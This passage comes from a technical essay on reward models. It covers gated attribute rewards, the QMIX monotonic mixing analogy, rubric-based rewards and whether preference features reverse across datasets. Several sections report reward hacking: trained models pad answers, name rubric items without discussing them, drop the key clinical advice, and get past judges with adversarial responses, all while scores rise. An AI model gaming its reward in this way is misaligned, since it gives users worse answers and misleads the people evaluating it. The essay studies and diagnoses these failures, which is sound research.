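With opposed scores for detail and brevity, the model fits both prompts exactly. The weights, including the 3 for correctness, add up to 6 under either prompt, so a softmax gate with β = 6 can produce them. The trick is general because any number is the difference between two non-negative ones. But the monotonicity guarantee is now empty, since a response can't become more detailed in this sense without becoming less brief. The individual weights are also hard to interpret. Under A, detail has a weight of 1 even though longer answers lose. And if the total weren't fixed at 6, we could add the same amount to both weights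 without changing any reward gap.

In the third row, the score itself reverses. A grader gives short answers 1 under A and long answers 1 under B, and the gate only decides how much this score matters. Go and colleagues' questions about detail and excess length work this way, and so can any of ArmoRM's scores, because the linear layer's input depends on both the prompt and the response. The guarantee therefore covers ArmoRM's score for helpfulness but not length, refusal or anything else that we can measure in the text.

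The effect of refusal on the reward can change sign between prompts even if the scorer ignores the prompt, because refusing moves two scores in opposite directions. Suppose it raises the safety score by 0.8 and lowers the helpfulness score by 0.7. With weights of 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on helpfulness, refusing changes the reward by 0.56 − 0.21 = 0.35. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, it changes the reward by 0.08 − 0.63 = −0.55. Both weights stay positive, but changing their sizes reverses the effect of refusal, which isn't one of the listed attributes.

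A feature that raises some scores and lowers none can't reverse in this way. This gives a direct test of a gated model. If one response scores at least as high as another on every attribute, no non-negative weights can rank it lower. If people reliably prefer the response with the lower scores, then an attribute is missing, a scorer is wrong, or a weight should be negative.

### The same limit in teams of agents

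Researchers have studied this limit most closely in QMIX, a method for training teams of agents that share one reward, such as the units of an army in the video game StarCraft II. In QMIX, as described in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020), each agent scores its possible actions from what it can see. A mixing network combines the scores of the chosen actions into a value for the whole team. Another network takes the full state of the game as input and produces the mixing weights, using absolute values so that none is negative. The state corresponds to the prompt, the agents' scores to the attribute scores, and the team's value to the reward.

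QMIX uses the constraint so that agents can act alone and training doesn't have to search every combination of actions. If a higher score for one agent's action never lowers the team's value, the best joint action is the one where every agent picks its own highest-scoring action.

*QMIX* (2018), the conference paper that introduced the method, also includes the comparison missing for ArmoRM, testing mixing weights that don't depend on the state. On two maps with mixed unit types, this version did about as well as adding up the agents' scores, or slightly better. The full method did better, and it needed both state-dependent weights and a mixing network that isn't just a weighted sum.

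An agent that can't tell which state the game is in may rank its actions wrongly. The mixing network has access to the state but can't correct the ranking, because its non-negative weights preserve each agent's order. Similarly, a non-negative gate that reads the prompt can strengthen or weaken the effect of a word count in a reward model, but can't reverse it.

The other failure occurs even if every agent sees everything. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, trained QMIX on a single-step game whose payoffs are neither additive nor monotone, and it didn't find the best joint action. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, analyse this payoff table, which they take from Son and colleagues:

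| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 | Agent 2 plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays 3 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Action 1 is the best choice if the other agent also plays it and the worst otherwise. QMIX must rank each agent's actions the same way whatever the other agent does, so it can't fit these payoffs exactly. If it ranks action 1 highest for both agents, its value for (1, 2) must be at least as high as its value for (2, 2), although the true payoffs are −12 and 0. The closest such fit has 8 in the top left corner and −6 in the other eight cells, with a total squared error of 8 × 6² = 288. If it ranks action 1 lowest for both agents, the closest fit has −8 in the corner and in the four cells whose true payoff is −12, with an error of 16² + 4 × 4² = 320.

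Rashid and colleagues give QMIX's fit as a third table, which is correct except for a −12 in the corner. Its squared error is 20² = 400, so it isn't the closest fit. For these payoffs, the closest fit does pick the right action, but only narrowly. If the 8 were a 6, the smallest squared error would still be 288 with action 1 ranked highest, but only 259 with it ranked lowest, so even the closest fit would choose the wrong action. Their diagnosis holds in that case, because QMIX weights the errors in all nine cells equally and the eight mediocre cells can together outweigh the one that matters.

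Later methods have loosened different parts of the design:

- QTRAN drops both the sum and the monotone mixing. It learns an unrestricted value for each joint action, and requires only that the agents' scores add up to that value at the best joint action and to at least that value everywhere else. Here each agent could score action 1 at 4 and the others at 0. The sums are 8 in the corner, 4 in the cells worth −12 and 0 elsewhere, so both agents choose action 1.
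- Weighted QMIX keeps the monotone mixing but shrinks the errors on joint actions other than the best. With a factor of 0.1 and a corner payoff of 6, ranking action 1 highest costs 29 and ranking it lowest costs 93. A second, unrestricted network supplies the training targets.
- *ConcaveQ* (2023) replaces the monotone mixing with a concave function, and *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) removes the constraint and relies on agents that mostly choose their current best actions during training to reach consistent solutions.

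More flexible designs haven't always produced better results. In Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues' StarCraft experiments, QTRAN did not do well on one map, took far longer than QMIX on another, and barely beat agents that learned independently.

Finding the best action is also easier than what a reward model has to do. QMIX finds the best joint action in a game with payoffs 2 and 1 in the first row and 1 and 8 in the second, but its closest fit gives the three smaller payoffs the same value, 4/3. This doesn't hurt a team that only plays the best action, but a reward model has to rank the worse responses too, because early in training a language model writes mostly those. When length helps a correct lesson and hurts a wrong one, a monotone model would score long and short wrong lessons equally, so it would not train the language model to stop elaborating its mistakes.

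A reward model also has no agents that must choose alone, so the practical reason for non-negative weights doesn't apply. A gate with signed outputs would fit the running example directly, but it could also assign a negative weight to safety on an unfamiliar prompt. Designers could constrain only the attributes they expect always to count and leave the gate free on the rest, which would build the division between the two groups of features into the model. They would still need scores that measure the attributes they are named after.

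### What the attribute scores measure

Published checks suggest that many named scores overlap heavily. Wang and colleagues found that most of their 19 scores correlate strongly with verbosity. Go and colleagues found mostly positive correlations among their features, which they explain by saying that some features address similar qualities. Asking only about helpfulness gave a win rate of 71%, the six most important features gave 75%, and all 14 gave 74%. The standard errors are 3 or 4 points, so we can't tell these results apart.

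Overlap makes the weights hard to interpret. If two scores always move together, weights of 0.3 and 0 give the same reward as weights of 0.5 and −0.2, so comparisons can't distinguish them. This may explain some odd weights in Go and colleagues' results. Readability has a weight of +0.18 when GPT-3.5 is the scorer and −0.12 when Flan-T5 is, on the same data with the same question. Helpfulness ranks first of the 14 with GPT-3.5 and ninth with Flan-T5, although Flan-T5's helpfulness score does well by itself. The two scorers may also understand the questions differently, and we can't tell from the weights which explanation is right.

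So a negative weight on readability isn't evidence that people dislike readable answers, and a change in a weight's sign between two models doesn't mean people's preferences reversed. Requiring non-negative weights would hide the problem without solving it, because a gate could still divide a total weight of 0.3 between two overlapping scores in any proportion. A gate that moved weight from one score to the other as the prompt changed would look sensitive to context even though the reward stayed the same.

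Scores with the same name can also measure different things. Two of ArmoRM's 19 scores are for helpfulness. One is trained to predict the ratings of 200 people in the United States, and the other to predict GPT-4's. Wang and colleagues keep them separate because the raters followed different instructions. Each dataset rates only some attributes, so the score for readable code was trained on coding examples alone. The gate still gives that score some weight on every prompt, including a request for a wedding speech, where nobody has checked what it measures.

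Some results depend on the overlap. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* proves that a high overall score guarantees a minimum level of attribute quality, which would let developers skip expensive attribute ratings. The proof assumes that the combined attribute scores correlate positively with the overall score. This is reasonable for ordinary data, but it concerns the combined scores, so a response could meet the guarantee and still do badly on a single attribute such as safety.

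In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that each attribute score is itself hard to interpret, and they replace the scores with sparse internal features that have fixed signed weights. Applying Reber and colleagues' rewriting method to each attribute score, instead of the whole reward, would test a named score more directly. If the correctness score rises when a rewrite only adds words, a positive weight on correctness is partly a length bonus, and that bonus also applies under prompt A.

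## Criteria written for each prompt

A gated reward model uses the same list of attributes for every prompt and changes only their weights, whereas a rubric can list different criteria for each prompt. Each criterion has a weight, and a judge, usually a language model, checks whether the response meets it. A rubric for prompt A might reward a response for saying that 91 isn't prime and for fitting on one line. A rubric for prompt B might reward a correct method, a worked example, and an explanation of why one can stop testing divisors at the square root. All these criteria have positive weights, but length still counts against a response to A and in favour of a response to B, because a response to B needs more than one line to meet its criteria.

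### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such checklists to train a language model on medical and scientific questions that no program can grade. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

r(x, y) = (w₁ × c₁ + … + wₖ × cₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets criterion j, and 0 otherwise. If the only criterion is "matches the known answer", this is the ordinary reward for tasks that a program can check.

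Language models wrote about 20,000 rubrics for each field from the questions and reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric labels using the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents as essential, showing the calculation step by step as important, and commenting on the patient's base deficit as optional. A fourth label, pitfall, covers common mistakes, and a response earns the points for a pitfall by avoiding the mistake. In training, the weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall.

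That last arrangement depends on careful wording. In the sample rubric on bicarbonate, the pitfall reads "Does not mention the risks" of overcorrection, which describes the fault. In a sample rubric on solubility, the pitfall says the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something, which describes avoiding the fault. Both are weighted −1, so a judge that took them literally would penalise a response for avoiding the second mistake. Removing all the pitfall criteria left the trained model's score at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the generated pitfalls were too unspecific to help, and inconsistent wording could have contributed.

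In their holistic alternative, the judge reads the response and the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, but there is no formula to inspect because the judge decides how to combine the criteria.

They tested both versions on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 with about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. The holistic version did best, beating a judge that used no rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Using the same four criteria for every prompt (correct, complete, concise and useful) worked less well than using rubrics for individual prompts.

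A smaller experiment compared sources of rubrics, using the holistic rating throughout. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Generated rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |
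| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric generated without a reference answer was hardly better than comparing the response with the reference directly. The weights mattered less than the criteria. In a separate test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

### Shared criteria and criteria for one conversation

Physicians wrote most of HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations, for example that the answer should give a particular drug dose. Its consensus criteria recur across conversations and cover decisions that matter in many of them, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, also combines the two kinds. Each case has 30 yes-or-no criteria, some specific to the case and others from a bank of 73 consensus criteria on matters such as safety and communication. Complex cases have a higher proportion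 of case-specific criteria than simple cases do.

Scores on the two kinds of criteria can move in opposite directions during training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a weighted sum of medical criteria. The model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same judge model graded both, so the difference comes from what the criteria measure.

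After training, the model wrote four times as much. It answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. A requirement like this applies to nearly every conversation, so a rubric written for one conversation can easily omit it. The comparison isn't a pure test of shared against specific criteria, though, because the consensus criteria were also not used in training.

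A language model, not a physician, assigned both scores by applying the physicians' criteria, so *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls the consensus score "appropriateness" and makes no claim about clinical usefulness. How closely language-model judges match physicians depends on the criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, cites a comparison in which the best of five such judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends checking agreement separately for each criterion, because a judge that recognises missing facts may still misjudge whether a treatment is appropriate.

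### Letting essential criteria gate the rest

A rubric might have one essential criterion of weight 5 and two extra criteria of weight 3 each. The plain sum adds the points a response earns and divides by 11. A gated version does the same if the response meets the essential criterion and gives 0 otherwise.

| Essential criterion | Extras met | Plain sum | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
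| Failed | 1 | 3/11 | 0 |
| Failed | 2 | 6/11 | 0 |
| Met | 0 | 5/11 | 5/11 |
| Met | 1 | 8/11 | 8/11 |
| Met | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Under the plain sum, a response that meets both extras but fails the essential criterion scores 6/11, while one that meets only the essential criterion scores 5/11. Gating reverses this ranking. Both scores are monotone, since meeting one more criterion never lowers them. But the gated score, like OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety, isn't additive, because an extra adds 3/11 when the response meets the essential criterion and nothing otherwise.

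Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a gate of this kind to train a model that answers questions about images. Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 means the response fails the criterion, and a score of at least 0.5 but below 1 means it partly meets it. The total is 0 if the response fails any essential criterion, only partly meets two or more of them, or contains repetition loops or mixed languages. Otherwise, the total is the weighted sum of the scores.

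Before applying the gate, they stretch each criterion's scores within the group of responses the model wrote to the same prompt, to magnify small differences. Suppose a response scores 0.9 on both of its essential criteria and the threshold between low and high scores is 0.5. If every response in the group also scores 0.9, the stretched scores are all 1 and the response passes the gate. If another response scores 1.0 on both, the 0.9s become 0.5s, the response counts as only partly meeting both criteria, and its reward is 0. A response's reward therefore depends partly on the other responses in its group.

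On each of three training sets, the method averaged higher over 15 benchmarks than ordinary training, which checks only the final answer: 77.7 versus 76.4, 78.1 versus 76.4, and 78.2 versus 77.4. The untrained model scored 73.5. These gains can't be credited to the gate alone, because the method also adds criteria and uses a program to check extracted values wherever it can. Removing that program made the judge easier to game, raising the share of adversarial responses that got undeserved credit from 18.0% to 21.2%.

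### What a weighted sum teaches a model

The clinical experiment shows how a weighted sum behaves without a gate. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded the change in reward. Naming a concrete item from the rubric without discussing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed the reward by 0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. For comparison, a harmless paraphrase changed it by about 1 point. A model can therefore raise its reward by dropping the key decision and adding a few rubric terms.

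The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies. A response earns a group's weight only if it meets all the criteria in that group. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if, for example, the response delays urgent care.

Grouping criteria changes how much each improvement raises the expected reward. For example, a group could contain the 5-point criterion and the two 3-point extras, and give credit only when a response meets all three. Assume the model always meets one extra, and independently meets the other 60% of the time and the essential criterion 20% of the time. Under the plain sum, a small increase in the chance of meeting the essential criterion raises the expected reward 5/3 as much as the same increase for the unreliable extra. In the group, it raises the expected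 reward three times as much, because meeting the essential criterion earns credit in the 60% of cases where the response meets both extras, while meeting the unreliable extra earns credit only in the 20% where the response meets the essential criterion.

| Training reward | Consensus criteria | Conversation-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
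| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one holistic rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost none of the loss, while regrouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third. The holistic rating and a version with partial credit for each group both did as well as ProRubric, so the improvement doesn't come from strict gating. In all the better versions, the judge never scores each criterion separately and then adds up the scores. ProRubric still adds its groups together, so padding still raises the score. The model trained with it wrote answers of 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training, and its consensus score stayed well below the untrained model's.

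The effect also varies by field. Under the weighted sum, scores on held-out criteria fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing, which the study does not explain.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same reversal earlier and explained it differently. It separates judge errors, where the judge credits criteria that a panel of stronger models rejects, from rubric gaps, where the rubric doesn't mention some faults. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reports that in these experiments, the share of newly credited criteria that the response hadn't really met grew from 39% to 65% over training with a weak medical judge. With a strong judge the share didn't grow, but judges that saw no rubric still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts.

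The two explanations are compatible. Regrouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss, which supports the case against the weighted sum. The rest of the loss could come from missing criteria, since conjunction can only combine criteria already in the rubric, and ProRubric's failure clauses add conditions that the original lists lacked. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries another defence, removing a random part of the rubric at each training step and scoring all the responses to a prompt on what remains, so that a fixed template is less likely to get a high reward.

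### Criteria that depend on one another

Gating treats one criterion as a condition for all the rest, but in many rubrics a condition applies to only some of the criteria. A worked example on primality deserves little credit if the method it illustrates is wrong, but clear wording might still deserve some. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "false credit" for points that a response receives even though the condition for them is not met.

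Their method, GEAR, has a language model draw links between the criteria of each rubric. A prerequisite link reduces a criterion's credit when the response fails the criterion it depends on. An activation link switches a criterion off altogether unless its condition holds. The judge gives each criterion a score pᵢ between 0 and 1, and GEAR adjusts it to

qᵢ = pᵢ × product over prerequisites and conditions j of (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ) × λ)

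where λ is the share of credit that survives if j fails: 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation link. Suppose the judge gives the worked example 0.9 and the method 0.1, with a strong link between them. The example's credit falls to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.25. The plain sum would leave it at 0.9, and a hard gate would set it to 0.

Lv and colleagues trained two language models with each rule and averaged their scores on benchmarks of health, writing and law:

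| Rule for combining criteria | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating along the links | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gating did worse than no gating, probably because the judge makes mistakes, and one wrongly failed condition removes the credit for everything that depends on it. In 300 human-labelled cases, hard gating kept only 23% of the credit that responses had properly earned, compared with 65% for GEAR. Yu and colleagues' gate is less exposed to the judge's mistakes because a program verifies many of the criteria. The choice of links also matters. On HealthBench, attaching links at random scored 55.8, slightly below the plain sum's 56.7, while GEAR scored 62.9. Two annotators judged 91.7% of 180 sampled links valid, but the audit didn't measure how many links were missing.

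Another option is to write the condition into the criterion, for example "gives a worked example of a correct method", and keep the plain sum. This raised the average over both models from 66.5 to 70.2, about half the gain from GEAR, which reached 73.3. GEAR's advantage came from scoring the condition and the criterion separately before combining them.

Activation links can make a rubric non-monotone, meaning that a response can lose points by meeting a criterion with a positive weight. Suppose giving medical advice earns 1 point, omitting a caution loses 3, and the penalty applies only to responses that give advice. A response with neither advice nor caution scores 0, and adding advice without a caution lowers the score to −2. In the plain sum, the same change raises the score from −3 to −2. The links are monotone in a narrower sense, since an unmet condition can only shrink whatever depends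 on it, and the total is monotone if every weight is positive. In this example, GEAR ranks the responses more sensibly than the plain sum, because advice that omits a needed caution can be worse than no advice.

### How many points a criterion is worth

Even with equal weights, criteria count unequally if the judge is surer about some than others. A criterion's score is often the logarithm of the ratio between the judge's probability of answering "yes" and its probability of answering "no". *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the gap between its average score for responses that meet it and for those that don't. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9. Two criteria with gains of 13 add up to 26 points, less than one criterion with a gain of 31, so a response that meets one criterion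 can outrank one that meets two.

Dividing each score by its gain to correct for this made the rankings worse. Even with gains computed from true labels, the share of groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores.

Their method, Dual-Center Clipping, limits extreme scores without equalising the gains. It sorts all the scores in a group of responses, splits them into a low and a high cluster, and takes the median of each. It then raises scores below the low median to that median and lowers scores above the high median to that median. If the medians were 0 and 15, the criterion with a gain of 31 would contribute at most 15 points, and the response that meets two criteria would win 26 to 15.

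The method ranked 77.2% of the groups correctly, compared with 75.3% for raw scores. On a harder set with 16 criteria and six responses per prompt, a stronger judge improved from 37.0% to 42.1%. Using the method as a training reward raised a model's score on a writing benchmark from 43.3 to 52.2, compared with 45.8 for raw scores.

Using the benchmark's own importance weights lowered ranking accuracy in four of ten comparisons and left it unchanged in two. This is weak evidence about whether those weights are right, because the test's correct order depends only on how many criteria each response meets, with each criterion counted once.

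Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace points with a method from exam scoring. They treat each criterion as a question that a better response is more likely to pass, and estimate the response's quality z from the whole pattern of passes and failures. The chance of passing criterion j is

Pⱼ = Φ(aⱼ × (z − bⱼ))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, bⱼ is the criterion's difficulty and aⱼ is how sharply it separates better responses from worse ones. The reward is the value of z that best explains the verdicts, given a bell-curve assumption about how quality varies.

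They prove that the point values that best distinguish responses close to quality z are proportional to aⱼφ(uⱼ) / (Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)), where uⱼ = aⱼ(z − bⱼ) and φ is the height of the bell curve. These values change with z, so when two criteria differ in difficulty or sharpness, no fixed set of points is best at every quality level. For an easy criterion (b = −1) and a hard one (b = 1), both with a = 1, the best points for a response of quality −1 are 1.6 for the easy criterion and 2.4 for the hard one. For a response of quality 1, these are reversed. A result is strong evidence about quality when a weak response passes a hard criterion or a good response fails an easy one.

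The reward rises whenever a response meets one more criterion, so it is monotone. But it isn't additive, as a third criterion of medium difficulty (b = 0) shows. With a prior variance of 1, the estimated quality is:

| | Easy criterion met, hard one failed | Hard criterion met, easy one failed |
|---|---|---|
| Medium criterion met | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Medium criterion failed | −0.34 | −0.25 |

Whether the easy or the hard criterion is worth more depends on whether the response meets the medium one, so no sum of fixed weights for the criteria can reproduce that ranking. This result depends on the shape of the curve. With a logistic curve, responses rank by the total sharpness of the criteria they meet, which is a sum.

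Models trained on this reward met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than models trained on points, averaged over four datasets. On the hard criteria in medicine and science, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points. Each condition had only one training run. The measure is also the share of criteria met, and in the clinical experiment this kind of score rose while the answers got worse. The method assumes that every criterion becomes easier to pass as a single quality rises. A rubric that asks for both thoroughness and brevity may violate this assumption.

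### Who makes the judgement

For a single prompt, a rubric with non-negative weights produces features that always count, provided no link switches on a penalty. But this holds only for the criteria on that prompt's list. "Fits on one line" earns points under prompt A but isn't in the rubric for prompt B. Someone still has to decide that A calls for a short answer and B for a long one. In the running example, that decision set the weight of length. Here it determines which criteria go on the list, and the rubric's writer makes it before seeing any response.

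Writing criteria for each prompt is more than a relabelling only if the writer, like a grader who checks correctness, doesn't know which responses people prefer. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics meet this condition because they come from the question and a reference answer. But a reference answer contains a judgement about what the prompt calls for. A model trained with rubrics that o3-mini wrote using the reference scored 35.9% on HealthBench, compared with 32.4% when o3-mini wrote the rubrics without it. Part of the context-dependent judgement therefore came from whoever wrote the reference.

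Criteria that appear in every rubric are the natural candidates for the part of the reward that always counts, but the weighted-sum formula doesn't give them a constant weight, because it divides by the rubric's total weight. Suppose every rubric includes "gives no dangerous advice" with weight 5. This criterion accounts for 45% of the reward in a rubric whose weights total 11, but only 10% in one whose weights total 50. Safety's share of the reward depends on how many other criteria the writer listed, and if rubrics can grow without limit, that share can shrink toward zero, so no part of it is constant. A developer could avoid this by scoring the shared criteria separately and adding them after the division.

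Having a writer choose the criteria for each prompt helps only if the writer chooses well. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics people wrote for individual queries helped judges separate good responses from bad ones better than coarser rubrics or none. Without examples or retrieved material, language models wrote sensible but generic criteria that agreed only moderately with the human ones. In Gunjal and colleagues' tests, the choice of model made a modest difference. Without reference answers, rubrics from six models led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%.

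Agreement with experts' criteria is also weak evidence that generated criteria are good. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) edited responses to pass generated criteria, then scored them on experts' rubrics. Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics overlapped moderately with the experts' in meaning, and the two sets of scores correlated, but editing responses to pass the model's rubrics did not improve their scores on the experts'. For all three models tested, edits that made a response worse by one rubric usually made it worse by the other, but improvements hardly carried over. Generated criteria can therefore be adequate for rejecting bad responses but a poor target for training, which pushes a model to satisfy them.

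## Preferences that reverse when the context changes

The reversal in the running example comes from its made-up values, −1 and +2. Whether real preferences reverse is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from public datasets of paired comparisons.

### Features that seem to count everywhere

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) looked for a short list of reasons behind most choices. They took 18,319 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, and had GPT-4o list the reasons a user might have had for each vote. It listed 4,469 different reasons. The researchers clustered these and dropped the rare clusters, which left 21 categories covering more than 89% of the reasons. Clarity appears in 48% of the pairs, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%.

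To check the list, they told 50 people which response had won and asked them to tick the likely reasons. People ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" only 8% of the time. They also ticked reasons from the same category more often than random reasons from the same topic, which is the basis for saying the categories hold across topics.

But we can't use the categories to check whether a feature keeps its sign, because GPT-4o had to phrase every reason as wanting more of something. It therefore records a user's wish for less detail as a preference for conciseness, and the list contains both thoroughness and conciseness. These two categories resemble the opposed scores for detail and brevity that let a gate with non-negative weights fit the running example. The weights do change with the topic. Humour hardly matters in conversations about computing and matters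 more in the arts. In computing, "concise" covers short code as well as short replies.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) measured how much weight a reward model gives to 19 features of a response. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of 160,800 comparisons, for these features. The researchers then regressed the model's rewards on the labels, with a separate constant for each pair to absorb effects of the prompt, and called each feature's coefficient its imprint. Harmlessness had an imprint of 2.09, so a harmless response scored about 2 points higher than a harmful one whose other features were the same. In a version of the model that hadn't been trained on HH-RLHF, the imprint was −0.85.

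An imprint is an average weight, so it can hide a reversal. The same problem arises when Zhang and colleagues sort their reward model's internal features into positive and negative ones by their overall correlation with people's choices. If a feature reverses with context, which group it falls into depends on the mix of prompts.

Average differences near zero are just as ambiguous. *Preference learning in shades of gray* found signs of refusal in 72–73% of both the chosen and the rejected responses in HH-RLHF, and chosen responses were only 16 characters longer on average. The paper concludes that single features have weak effects and that interactions between them matter, but its evidence for interactions is thin. Adding four features to a text-only model raised its AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5, from 0.74 to 0.84. Adding them one at a time raised it by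 0.03 for length, 0.06 for toxicity, 0.02 for refusal and 0.05 for similarity to the prompt. These gains add up to 0.16, more than the joint gain of 0.10, which suggests that the features overlap. The paper doesn't report results for the full model without its interaction terms, so we can't tell what those terms contributed.

As with politeness, refusal may have opposite effects that cancel out. This is plausible in HH-RLHF because, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) note in *Distributional Preference Learning*, raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness.

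### Features that reverse between datasets

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, trained a sparse autoencoder to find features instead of choosing them in advance. Its input is the difference between the text embeddings of the two responses in a pair, and it describes each pair with about four active features out of 32. A language model names each feature, and a regression estimates how much the feature changes a response's chance of winning, controlling for the difference in length. Across seven datasets, these features achieved about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing.

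Their results for HH-RLHF support the idea that opposite effects cancel, because holding back helps responses to some requests and hurts responses to others. Responses that went along with violent or illegal requests won 14 percentage points less often, and so did responses that deflected or expressed uncertainty when they could have answered directly.

To compare datasets, the researchers had a language model judge which response in a pair showed more of a given feature, for 10,000 pairs per dataset. Several features changed sign:

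| Feature | Counts for a response | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Flippant jokes | Reddit, Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal tone | Reddit, Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF, PRISM |
| Critical stance, stressing drawbacks | Reddit | Community Alignment |

PRISM is a set of conversations in which people discussed values and controversial subjects with 21 different models. Chatbot Arena also stands out on refusals, which lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points, often because the other response complied with a toxic request. Movva and colleagues treat these votes as errors. When they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, a reward model's accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its other scores didn't get worse.

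Two features predicted choices in the same direction across datasets: answering directly and on topic, and using structured formatting instead of paragraphs. On Community Alignment, the first raised a response's chance of being chosen by 36 points, and writing in paragraphs lowered it by 48. Whether a response is on topic depends on the prompt by definition. Formatting is defined without reference to the prompt, but a user who asks for a letter presumably doesn't want bullet points.

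The reversals may not be caused by context. Reddit and HH-RLHF differ in their prompts, but also in who judged the responses, what the judges were told, and which people or models wrote the responses. Any of these differences could explain why the datasets disagree about jokes. The regression also controls only for length, so jokes may be correlated with something else that people on Reddit like.

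The datasets also differ in which preferences they can measure. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instructions, but PRISM's responses differed mostly in style and in whether the model engaged at all, while Community Alignment's differed in content. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, the data contain no information about preferences for formality, so a search for reversals in those preferences will find none.

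Movva and colleagues could predict choices no better from embeddings of the prompt and response together than from embeddings of the response alone. They suggest that responses often reveal the prompt, as when an answer opens with "For a trip to Rome under $1000". In that case the context still matters, but the model can infer it from the response. A general-purpose embedding may also fail to capture how a prompt changes the value of a joke. The result therefore shows that simple methods gain little from the prompt on these data, but not that feature weights are constant across contexts.

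### Reversal, disagreement and noise

Suppose long answers beat short ones in 60% of comparisons. This could happen because the prompt decides which answer is better, because people have different tastes, or because people choose somewhat at random. The overall figure is the same in all three cases, but researchers could tell them apart by collecting repeated judgements.

| Why the long answer wins 60% | Same person, same pair, asked twice | Two people, same pair | Same person, two different prompts |
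|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers it on 60% of prompts | 100% agree | 100% agree | 52% agree |
| 60% of people prefer it on every prompt | 100% agree | 52% agree | 100% agree |
| Everyone picks it 60% of the time, at random | 52% agree | 52% agree | 52% agree |

The 52% is the chance that two independent choices match (0.6² + 0.4²). Real data will mix the three causes, and the usual design, with one person judging each pair once, can't separate them.

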